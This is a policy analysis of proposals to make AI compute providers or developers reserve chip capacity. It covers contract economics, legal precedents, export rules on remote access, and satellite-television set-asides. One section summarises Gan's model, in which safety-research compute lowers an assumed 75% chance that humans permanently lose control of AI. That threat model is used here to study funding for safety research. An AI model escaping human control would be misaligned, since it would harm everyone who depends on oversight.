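Suppose a provider earns $2,000 an hour from 1,000 chips, 600 of which are on fixed contracts at $2 an hour each. If it reserves 200 chips without payment, it can set a new price only for the other 200. It would need to charge $4 an hour for each of those to recover all its revenue, but nobody will pay that if other providers charge $2.50. At $2.50, it earns $1,700 an hour in total and loses $300. Two providers with the same chips can therefore lose very different amounts, depending on when their contracts end.

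CoreWeave is much closer to the fixed-contract case. The company says customers with committed contracts provided 98% of its revenue in the first quarter. On 31 March it had $98.8 billion of contracted revenue left to earn. It expected to earn 36% of that within two years, another 39% over the next two, and the rest by early 2033.

Some contracts deal with new laws explicitly. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS*, a law firm's guide to renting GPUs as a service, lists the risk of regulatory change and the right to terminate among the main points for negotiation. A change-of-law clause could let the provider add the cost of a new duty to the rent, so the tenants would pay the missing $400. It could instead excuse the provider from delivering the reserved chips, so the tenant would lose capacity and the provider would lose rent. If the clause let the tenant terminate, the provider could lose the entire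 contract over a duty covering a fifth of the chips.

Lenders look closely at these clauses because they often take customer contracts as security, along with the chips. If rents fell, a tenant could use the new duty as an excuse to escape an expensive contract, just when the neocloud would have the most trouble replacing that tenant. The statute could prevent this by specifying that complying with the duty doesn't give either side a right to terminate.

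The statute would also have to address the penalties providers owe when service is unavailable. CoreWeave allows in its accounts for credits it may owe customers under availability agreements, and it could owe such credits if it moved a customer's machines into a reserve to comply with the statute. It also has the right to resell some capacity that customers have committed to, and a reserve could use that capacity with less disruption.

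Some large contracts are more flexible. SpaceX will soon be able to leave its agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, so it could ask for a higher price before a duty took effect. Anthropic, as the tenant, has less freedom with most of its suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That figure comes from an earlier, confidential prospectus.

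A government could avoid most of these problems by phasing the duty in. Applying it only to new contracts would be slow, because almost two-thirds of CoreWeave's March backlog would still be outstanding, and exempt, in March 2028. Applying it to newly installed chips would be faster. CoreWeave doubled its active power in the first nine months of 2026, so a 20% duty on the capacity added in that period would equal 10% of its fleet.

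Providers often sell new capacity before they switch it on, so they would need notice before a duty took effect. A duty that started at 5% and rose by five percentage points a year would reach 20% in its fourth year. Providers could then include the reserve in each new contract from the start, and they would need to raise prices by about 5% in the first year.

### Free capacity, paid access and compensation

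The provider's loss depends on what the users of the reserve pay. If the normal price is p and they pay q for their share r of the chips, the provider has to charge everyone else (p − rq) ÷ (1 − r) to earn the same revenue. With a normal price of $2 and a 20% reserve, the other customers have to pay $2.50 if the reserve is free, $2.25 if its users pay $1, and the usual $2 if its users pay full price.

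Paid priority access is a much lighter duty than free capacity because the provider still gets paid, though it has to accept certain customers and perhaps offer them shorter contracts. This would help a start-up that can pay but can't find a suitable contract, but would do little for a university laboratory that can't afford the chips it finds.

Giving the government priority in an emergency creates a different cost, because the tenant it displaces might lose days of work on a training run. Paying the provider $2 an hour for the government's use wouldn't compensate the tenant, so the contract or statute would have to specify who covers that loss.

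A government could also give researchers free access and pay the provider for it. In the example this would cost $400 an hour. CoreWeave expects annualised revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, so a fifth of its capacity would cost the government about $4 billion a year at current prices.

Compensation would be difficult to set while rents are changing so quickly. A fixed rate could fall far behind market rents within one quarter. Paying the current market rate would partly reward providers for scarcity the duty had created. The government could use the average price in each provider's existing contracts, but a provider with old, cheap contracts would then receive less than a competitor for the same chip.

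Compensation also wouldn't fully protect other customers. The provider wouldn't need to charge them more, but there would still be 200 fewer chips for them to rent, and in a tight market the price could rise anyway.

### Should customers or capabilities research give up the compute?

Whoever pays for the reserved chips, somebody also loses the use of them. If the chips go to safety research, the compute can come from serving customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares these sources in a model of a single frontier developer, where customers' losses are measured in services instead of dollars. Customers lose when they get less computing or wait longer for better AI models.

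In the baseline, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. It takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms the best human experts. During those months there is a 75% chance of a catastrophe, in which humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

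The regulator may reduce the value of services to customers over those 18 months by up to 11.5%. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute customers get, so each additional chip adds less value than the one before. Customers' share can therefore fall from 45% to 35.2%, a loss of 22% of their compute, before reaching that limit. Safety research then gets 14.8%.

In the model, safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the baseline rate of learning continues without any dedicated compute, for example because the developer studies models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If s is that share, learning proceeds at this multiple of its baseline rate:

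y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)

Nearly tripling the safety share, to 14.8%, speeds up learning by about 36%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the developer concentrates the extra safety compute early in the period. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

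Capabilities research keeps its 50% in these calculations. Taking compute from it would also give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But it would extend the 18-month period, at the end of which, in the model, capabilities research stops and its chips become available for other work. Customers would therefore wait longer for better AI models and for any chips they can use.

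Gan finds that the best source of safety compute depends on how much of the total compute customers could use after capabilities research ends. If they could use more than 63.5%, it is better to take the next unit from customers now, so that they get the chips used for capabilities research sooner. If they could use less, capabilities research should contribute too. In Gan's main case, customers could use 95%, so they give up the compute. In an alternative case, they could use only 45%, and the best constant split cuts capabilities research to about 41%.

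The answer also depends on how the developer divides its compute at the start. If capabilities research uses more than about 64%, taking safety compute from research is cheaper, however much customers could use later. This 64% is research's share before the change, whereas the 63.5% threshold applies to what customers could use afterwards. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that taking safety compute from research would be cheaper. But that 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so research's share could be below 64%.

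Gan's percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not estimates of the actual risk from AI. Gan chose the hazard functions and assumes that a regulator can see every use of compute and enforce the rules on it. The model accounts for rivals only by limiting delays to 12 months. Total compute doubles every six months under any rule, so a costly duty never discourages anyone from buying chips. The main case also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. When Gan lets the danger continue beyond that in a test of constant shares, the same service budget leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

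If cloud providers carried the duty, the developer would choose whether to cut compute for customers or for research, so the comparison between the two is more useful than the exact probabilities. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company values another unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit could earn. Anthropic might therefore cut compute for customers to protect its research, even where cutting research would be better according to the model.

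### Governments could buy the capacity instead

Governments can also provide computing capacity without requiring any company to reserve it. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls this public compute and divides existing programmes into four types. The US Department of Energy and the EU's EuroHPC programme run large general-purpose supercomputers. Britain's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource focus on AI. Decentralised provision includes China's network of city-owned data centres. India's national AI programme includes vouchers for use with commercial providers.

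Public machines built for AI can support safety research, and the government controls who uses them. But they take time to plan and build, and their chips may be old by the time researchers can use them. Vouchers work faster and let users choose their provider, though Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate the market.

Governments could realistically buy capacity at the scale of some current public programmes. The 67 million GPU-hours that start-ups requested from Britain's Sovereign AI Fund would cost about $134 million at the example's price of $2 per GPU-hour, and about $770 million at the $11.50 Google pays SpaceX. A government could budget for either sum without imposing a 20% duty on an entire industry.

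It is harder to justify charging taxpayers for frontier safety research than for university access, because the developer creates the risk that the research is meant to reduce. A quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would cost around $5.2 billion a year, even at $2 an hour. Researchers studying an unreleased model would still need Anthropic's permission.

The government would face the same shortage as other buyers, and suppliers would probably ask it for the same long contracts and large deposits. It can accept such terms more easily than a start-up, and its promise to pay could help a neocloud borrow for new capacity. Nvidia has already made a similar commitment to CoreWeave. Under an order worth $6.3 billion, it agreed to pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*.

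A government that copied this arrangement would get chips only when nobody else wanted them. To guarantee access, it would have to buy a fixed amount and keep paying when demand was weak. If suppliers refused to sell, a law could give the government the right to buy a set share at the market price. In the example of 1,000 chips, it would pay $400 an hour for 200 of them. The provider would keep its revenue, and taxpayers could see the cost of the reserve in the annual budget.

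The government could raise the money through a levy on compute instead of general taxation. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research. A levy of 50 cents an hour on each of the 800 chips left for other customers would raise the same $400 an hour. If the provider passed all of it on, those customers would pay $2.50 an hour per chip, the same as if the provider had to give the 200 chips away.

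## How have laws divided duties between developers and compute providers?

Most AI laws so far require companies to report or plan something, not to give up computing capacity. But their drafters also had to decide whether to regulate developers, whoever runs the machines, or both. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required different information from each group.

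### The executive order of 2023

The order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to collect information from AI developers. Companies developing a very capable model, or intending to, had to tell the government how they trained and protected the model, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and how it performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

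The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster was covered if its machines shared one data centre and a fast network, and had a combined theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, and the order didn't specify which to count. The threshold was therefore about 100,000 H100s using the 16-bit figure, or 50,000 using the 8-bit figure.

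The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud companies. The companies would have to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers.

If the order were still in force, Anthropic would have to report any covered model it trained at Colossus 1, and SpaceX would have to report the cluster. The cloud rules wouldn't apply, because Anthropic is American. Anthropic might have to report the cluster too, since a tenant that has contracted for a whole site might also "possess" it. Duplicate reports would do little harm, but the same wording in a reservation duty could require both companies to reserve capacity on the same chips.

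The Commerce Department proposed the cloud rules in January 2024. That September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and cluster holders, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, before the department had finalised either proposal. The department kept its authority to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, because that came from a separate order Trump had signed in January 2021.

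### California's duties for cluster operators

SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, came closer than the executive order to regulating cloud companies as such. It would have required developers of covered models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have placed separate duties on anyone operating a computing cluster, defined by the same speed as in the order, 10^20 operations per second.

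These duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and why it wanted the machines, and assess whether it planned to train such a model. The operator had to check again before each further use of that size and keep the records for seven years. It also had to be able to promptly shut down anything the customer was training or running on its machines.

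A developer could have stayed below the operators' threshold by splitting a training run between two of them. Suppose the run needs 10^26 operations, and the developer does 60% of the work at one cloud company and 40% at another. Neither company supplies enough computing to train the model, so neither has to ask the developer any questions. The developer is still covered, because its own threshold counts the whole run. This result is inferred from how the bill set the two thresholds. It is a reason to place any duty that depends on total computing on the developer.

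In his veto message, the governor criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models, but didn't single out the operators' duties. The narrower law California passed a year later nevertheless omitted those duties.

### Laws that bind the developer alone

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a developer from avoiding these duties by moving sales to a sister company. A well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing is exempt from the heavier duties, regardless of how much computing it rents.

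New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that identified large developers by their spending on training compute, then amended it to follow California's approach more closely, including the $500 million revenue test. Neither state imposes comparable duties on the company that runs the hardware.

The EU's AI Act also regulates "providers". The provider of a general-purpose AI model is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. A cloud company doesn't become a provider by renting out the machines. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

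| Measure | Party bound | Compute trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers, cluster holders and, through planned rules, cloud companies | 10^26 operations for a model, 10^20 per second for a cluster | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Developers and cluster operators | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a customer using enough compute to train such a model | Vetoed in September 2024 |
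| SB 53, California | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large frontier developers | 10^26 operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Act, European Union | Developers that put models on the EU market | 10^25 operations | Model duties began in August 2025 |

### Why renting doesn't avoid these thresholds

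All five measures count the operations used to train a model, regardless of who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of 276,000 H100s, which would perform 10^26 operations in about ten and a half days at 40% of their theoretical speed. A developer that trained a model there for two weeks would pass the threshold whether it owned the site, leased it or bought the time from a reseller.

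SB 1047's $100 million cost test used the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a developer that owned its chips had to value the run as if it had rented them. Without that rule, an owner could have argued that the run cost only the electricity because its chips were already paid for.

Renting compute therefore doesn't by itself take a developer outside these laws. A badly drafted reservation duty would create the sale-and-leaseback gap, but legislatures already have wording that avoids it.

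But the thresholds differ in which operations they count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually leave out trial runs and later improvements, and cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

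The EU's cumulative total of training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and generating synthetic data. SB 53 adds the compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes to the compute used for the original training run. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it using more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

The European wording could matter for the contractor that generates training data for a developer on its own machines. It describes activities without specifying who carries them out, so the contractor's operations arguably belong in the developer's total. The developer would still have to get the number of operations from the contractor.

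A legislature couldn't simply reuse one of these totals to set the size of a reserve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using training compute as a filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, because developers can estimate it beforehand and others can verify it afterwards. A filter only has to show whether a company has passed a threshold, while a reserve of 25% requires a running total of all the computing the company uses, including what it uses to serve customers. The article notes that, for widely used systems, serving customers can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

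Suppose two developers each train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then one serves a few laboratories and the other serves 100 million people. SB 53's compute test gives the same result for both, but a reserve based on all compute used would be far larger for the second. The laws can help decide whom to bind, but a statute requiring a reserve would still need to measure capacity in GPU-hours.

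### Know-your-customer rules

SB 1047's operator duties and the cloud rules proposed in 2024 both borrow from banking regulation. Banks must establish who their customers are because criminals need accounts and the bank deals with them directly. A cloud company is in a similar position. A foreign developer can train a model on American chips without opening an office in the United States or importing any hardware. The company that rents it the machines may be the only one under US jurisdiction that knows the developer exists.

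A cloud company can also check a customer before the first job starts, while a developer's report depends on whether the developer is willing to file it.

California's SB 1047 would have supported a reservation duty better than the 2024 proposal. The 2024 proposal required identity checks only on foreign customers, so the government would not have learned from it how much capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. SB 1047 covered every customer above a certain size. To compare a developer's reported total with its suppliers' records, a state would need a rule like SB 1047's that also required suppliers to record how much capacity they supplied to each customer.

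A provider can also have a customer's name without knowing who the customer really is. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, lists ways to evade customer checks. A company can hide its owners behind anonymous shell companies, disguise its location with a virtual private network, or split a training run across several clusters so that no supplier sees its full size.

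A rule can also depend on what the customer does, for instance by restricting AI training but not video streaming. Tan points out that this makes the cloud company responsible for telling the two apart. A rule could avoid this by restricting only chips far more powerful than streaming or storage needs. The cloud company would then know from its inventory which customers to examine, without having to read their code.

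### Why export rules missed rented chips

Know-your-customer checks have become most important in export control, the area of American law where renting chips let companies avoid a rule. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The law behind these rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports, re-exports and transfers of an item within a foreign country. A company in Shanghai could therefore avoid the restrictions by renting a chip in Indonesia, because the chip stayed there.

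The bureau used to take this view. In guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it said that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the seller wasn't sending the user any goods, software or technology. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

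In October 2023 the bureau extended its chip rules to shipments to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't specify whether a data centre in Malaysia held its chips "for" the Chinese company that rented them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing to China.

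Tan gives two examples of the scale. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Much of the capacity in South-East Asia is intended to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

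Chinese companies could also rent from data centres inside the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens but has much less evidence for it, and suggests that Chinese companies prefer third countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. The bureau had little power over these rentals, because selling chips to a company in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

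### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that supplies, or will supply, a significant volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, such as a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group.

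"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even if each newer chip counts as only one H100, INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about three times the threshold and Tencent's 15,000 are about twenty times.

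The bureau adds up the access of all the restricted customers at one data centre. Five Chinese companies that each rent 200 H100s from the same operator would together pass the threshold, although none comes close alone. Data centres count as one if they are "linked", sharing resources and workloads as a unified whole, so an operator that splits 1,000 rented chips between two connected buildings still needs a licence. But a Chinese company can rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators, 2,800 in total, without taking any operator over the threshold, provided that the operators have no other restricted customers. Operators under SB 1047 would also have missed customers that spread their computing across unrelated providers.

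Operators are directly responsible if the use of their chips changes. If a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the bureau treats the new use as a transfer within Japan. The owner, the operator or another party responsible for the change must then get a licence, even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale, this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and data centres abroad run by American companies are not exempt.

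Operators that were already supplying that much computing to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The only exception covers systems that just recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies, and the exporter must report the arrangement.

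The rule also spreads know-your-customer checks along the supply chain. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping the chips. WilmerHale interprets the rule as presuming, in that case, that the exporter knows of a violation. The American government can therefore use exporters to get information from foreign operators it has never dealt with, because those operators want the exporters' chips.

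The bureau also maintains that some of the rentals were already illegal because the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule covered them. It points to data centres where a restricted company was the buyer or used more than half of the compute, and tells companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. The bureau's earlier guidance is hard to reconcile with those claims, and a cloud company that relied on it could reasonably feel misled.

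### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The bureau issued the rule without waiting for a law it had wanted. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 act so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export and transfer. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network connection, of an item under American jurisdiction. The department could require a licence for access that posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

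The bill would give the department the power to write rules and penalise companies that broke them, but it wouldn't itself ban any rental. According to Tan's article, this power would cover data centres inside the United States as well as abroad. It would therefore extend to the Chinese company renting in Virginia, which the November rule doesn't cover, according to ChinaTalk.

It would also settle doubts about the existing rule. The 2018 act clearly lets the government attach conditions to a chip before it leaves the country. It is much less clear that an operator "transfers" a chip within Japan when it changes tenants. WilmerHale observes that the bureau campaigned for the bill on the apparent premise that it needed a new statute, then claimed much of the same authority without one. A foreign operator could cite that campaign in a challenge to the rule.

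The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee. In mid-November the bill had still not cleared the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't pass before a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

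Some of what it proposes may become law through the AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill on congressional oversight of chip exports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions to that bill covering Chinese access through overseas data centres. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one.

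### Objections to controlling remote access

One strategic objection is that Washington can threaten to cut off Chinese companies as long as they depend on American chips in other countries but, as Tan notes, can carry out the threat only once. China can also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which are needed for the magnets in American weapons. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year.

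Cloud companies also keep logs, and American intelligence agencies can legally demand information about foreign users from providers in the United States. If Chinese developers move to domestic chips, the agencies would lose that source. Tan considers how valuable the source is an open question, and people outside the agencies probably can't settle it.

Countries that host the data centres would lose revenue and customers and have to accept American rules within their own borders. Operators there would bear most of the cost of the checks, since the bureau already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips. If the burden became heavy enough, they might buy Chinese chips instead, though China has few to export for now.

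With the November rule, the government has used some of the leverage that Tan said it was holding back, so part of this debate is now out of date. The objections about cost and enforcement apply to the rule as much as to the bill, and more strongly to any attempt to make foreign operators reserve capacity.

### What this means for a reserve held abroad

None of these sources proposes a reservation duty on foreign operators, so this is an inference from the export rules. American export law can reach a company with no American headquarters, staff or customers, because its rules can still apply to an advanced chip after it leaves the country. The government could therefore make reserving capacity a condition of the export licence. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could buy 10,000 chips if it kept 2,000 of them for approved safety researchers.

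The condition would work best for new chips. For chips already abroad, the November rule requires a licence only if the operator supplies significant computing to restricted companies, whether it started before the rule or starts later. The government could attach a reserve to that licence too, but it would need a new statute to impose one on operators that serve only other customers. Even for new chips, the legal basis could be weak. The 2018 act protects national security and foreign policy, which might cover a reserve for defending against cyberattacks, but a reserve for university access to computing would be harder to justify.

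Enforcement would be weaker still. The government can threaten to refuse more chip licenses to an operator that breaks its promise. That is a serious threat to a company that is expanding, but an operator that has finished buying could ignore that threat for the three or four years until its hardware needed replacing. Checking customers costs money, but giving away a fifth of the machines would cost a fifth of the revenue, so operators would be much more tempted to buy Chinese chips.

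The export rule also lets the owner, the operator or another responsible party obtain the licence. That flexibility is harmless when the only requirement is that somebody has one. For a reserve, the licence would have to name one of these parties, so that two companies didn't both count the same 2,000 chips towards their reserves.

The host country might want a reserve as well. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give it the information to set its own quota. If Malaysia and the United States each demanded 20% for different purposes, the operator would have 6,000 of its 10,000 chips left to sell. The governments could agree to count one reserve towards both duties, but only if they accepted the same users.

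A simpler option for the United States would be to apply the duty to all the capacity American companies run worldwide. Tan reports that American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Congress could require Microsoft to count its sites there when calculating its reserve, but let it hold the reserved machines in Virginia. The duty would not cover foreign operators, so they would have a price advantage over Microsoft in the same city.

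Chip makers could press foreign operators through their sales terms. Nvidia has told buyers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Nvidia's limit is a share of a company's GPUs, while the November rule sets a fixed number, so they restrict different companies. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rented 600 to Chinese firms would break Nvidia's limit but stay within the November rule. If an operator with 100,000 rented them 40,000, it would meet Nvidia's limit but need a licence, because 40,000 is more than fifty times the rule's threshold. A chip maker could also put a reserve in its sales contracts, but it would have little reason to impose one on its own customers unless a law required it to.

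### Federal bills and priority for American buyers

None of the enacted or proposed measures described here requires anyone to reserve a share of AI compute. California's SB 53 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the state would arrange that capacity for itself, and the law imposes no quota on private companies.

The federal bills of 2026 have other aims. The draft FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would set minimum safety standards for powerful models and generally let states keep laws that protect people at least as well, according to Kasanmascheff. Like the state laws, it covers models and their developers. Lawmakers have also cleared three measures for the defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review certain chip exports, and the version introduced in the House would give it 30 days to block a licence.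 The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The Gain AI Act, a bill from the previous year sponsored by Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, came closer to a duty to reserve. It would have required sellers of AI chips to offer them to American companies before sending them to China. The other proposals hardly mention sellers. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the bill, with White House support, and that Congress dropped it from last year's defence package. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks asked him why Nvidia had fought the bill, and Huang replied that he didn't know its details.

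Giving American buyers priority in sales would serve most of the purposes discussed so far less well than a reserve would. Suppose a chip maker has 1,000 chips, American companies want 900 and Chinese companies want 300. The American companies get their 900 and the Chinese companies get the other 100. If American demand rises to 1,500, all the chips stay in the country, but the bill as Eastland describes it doesn't rank American buyers against each other. A university that couldn't outbid Microsoft before the law still couldn't, and a developer that bought the chips could use all of them for capabilities research.

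## How did other industries choose who must reserve capacity?

For decades, television, electricity and oil companies have had duties to set aside capacity, unlike AI companies. The US military also pays airlines to keep aircraft available. These schemes bind different parties. None of the laws or official evaluations covering them discusses AI chips, so the comparisons with computing are inferences.

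| Scheme | Party bound | Size of the reserve | Who may use it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US satellite television | Company licensed to run the satellite | 4% of video channels | Noncommercial educational programmers | Mostly the satellite company |
| US cable television | Cable operator | 10% or 15% of channels on larger systems | Programmers with no ties to the operator | The programmer |
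| Electricity in California | Company that sells power to customers | Expected peak demand plus a margin, for years 15% | The grid operator, on behalf of all customers | Power suppliers, then their customers |
| EU oil stocks | Member states | 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is greater | Governments, in a supply crisis | Oil companies or a public agency, then fuel buyers |
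| Civil Reserve Air Fleet | Airlines that volunteer | Whatever they pledge by contract | The US military | The Department of Defense |

### Satellite television: binding the licence holder

The U.S. Code's *Direct broadcast satellite service obligations*, enacted in 1992, requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make satellite television companies reserve 4% to 7% of their channels for noncommercial educational programmes. The FCC chose 4% because the industry was young and the agency wanted satellite companies to compete with cable. At 4%, DirecTV, which claimed 175 channels in 1996, would have had to reserve seven.

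Some satellite companies sold television to viewers themselves. Others rented capacity to a distributor, which chose the channels and signed up subscribers. The law's definition of a "provider" could cover either the satellite's owner or the distributor, and companies argued for years over which it meant. The FCC (1998) decided that the satellite's licence holder was responsible for reserving capacity. The FCC could revoke a licence, but against an unlicensed distributor it could use only fines and orders to stop, which required court action. It also knew more about who owned the licensed companies.

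Four companies, including the satellite operators Loral and PanAmSat, objected that satellite owners had nothing to do with the programmes. In its *Second Order on Reconsideration of First Report and Order* (2004), the FCC accepted that the definition could include tenants but left final responsibility with licence holders.

The best reason to make a licensed company responsible for a reserve is that a regulator can revoke its licence if it doesn't comply. That reason doesn't apply to cloud companies in the United States, which need no federal licence to rent out chips. Congress would have to create one or rely on fines, which work equally well against a developer.

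Because satellite owners' duty depended on what their tenants did, the FCC also let an owner rely on a tenant's written statement that it was complying. The owner could require that statement in the lease. It didn't have to check the statement unless there was evidence of a breach, and it wasn't liable for a false statement that it had reasonably believed. At Colossus 1, a similar rule would let Anthropic certify to SpaceX that it was using the reserved chips for safety research. But outsiders can't see what Anthropic's chips are doing, whereas anyone with a satellite dish could see whether a channel was showing educational programmes.

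Satellites with foreign licences could also serve American homes. Exempting their operators would have given them an advantage over American ones, so the FCC imposed the duty on the licensed ground stations that communicated with the satellites. Chips in Malaysia can serve a customer in Virginia over an ordinary internet connection, so a computing law would have no equivalent licensed ground station to regulate.

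### How the FCC measured the reserve

In 1998, the FCC had to decide whether to measure satellite television companies' reserved capacity in hours of programming or whole channels. The companies wanted the flexibility of hours, but the FCC required whole channels because it expected hours to cause "overwhelming computation, monitoring, and enforcement problems." Reserved AI computing capacity could similarly be measured in GPU-hours or as a fixed group of machines. Cloud companies already record GPU-hours for billing, so the calculation would be easier than it was for television, but whole machines would still be easier to inspect.

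The number of channels on a satellite changed from week to week as compression improved, so the FCC's *Other DBS Public interest obligations* (2021) bases the reserve on the average of four quarterly measurements from the previous year. That method would let a fast-growing neocloud reserve less than the required percentage of its current capacity. If it had 100, 130, 160 and 190 units of capacity in the four quarters and started the next year with 200, a 20% duty on the average of 145 would require 29 units, or 14.5% of what it now has.

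The FCC refused to exempt channels that were already under contract to other programmers. It reasoned that an exemption would delay the reserve and unfairly burden new companies, which had no such contracts. It also thought the industry had had enough warning. A federal court had struck down the set-aside in 1993 as a violation of the satellite companies' free speech, and an appeals court had restored it in August 1996, according to Current's *Set-aside of DBS capacity for noncommercial use upheld by appeals court*. The FCC issued its rule more than two years after the appeals ruling and six years after the law, a period in which a data centre could replace most of its AI chips.

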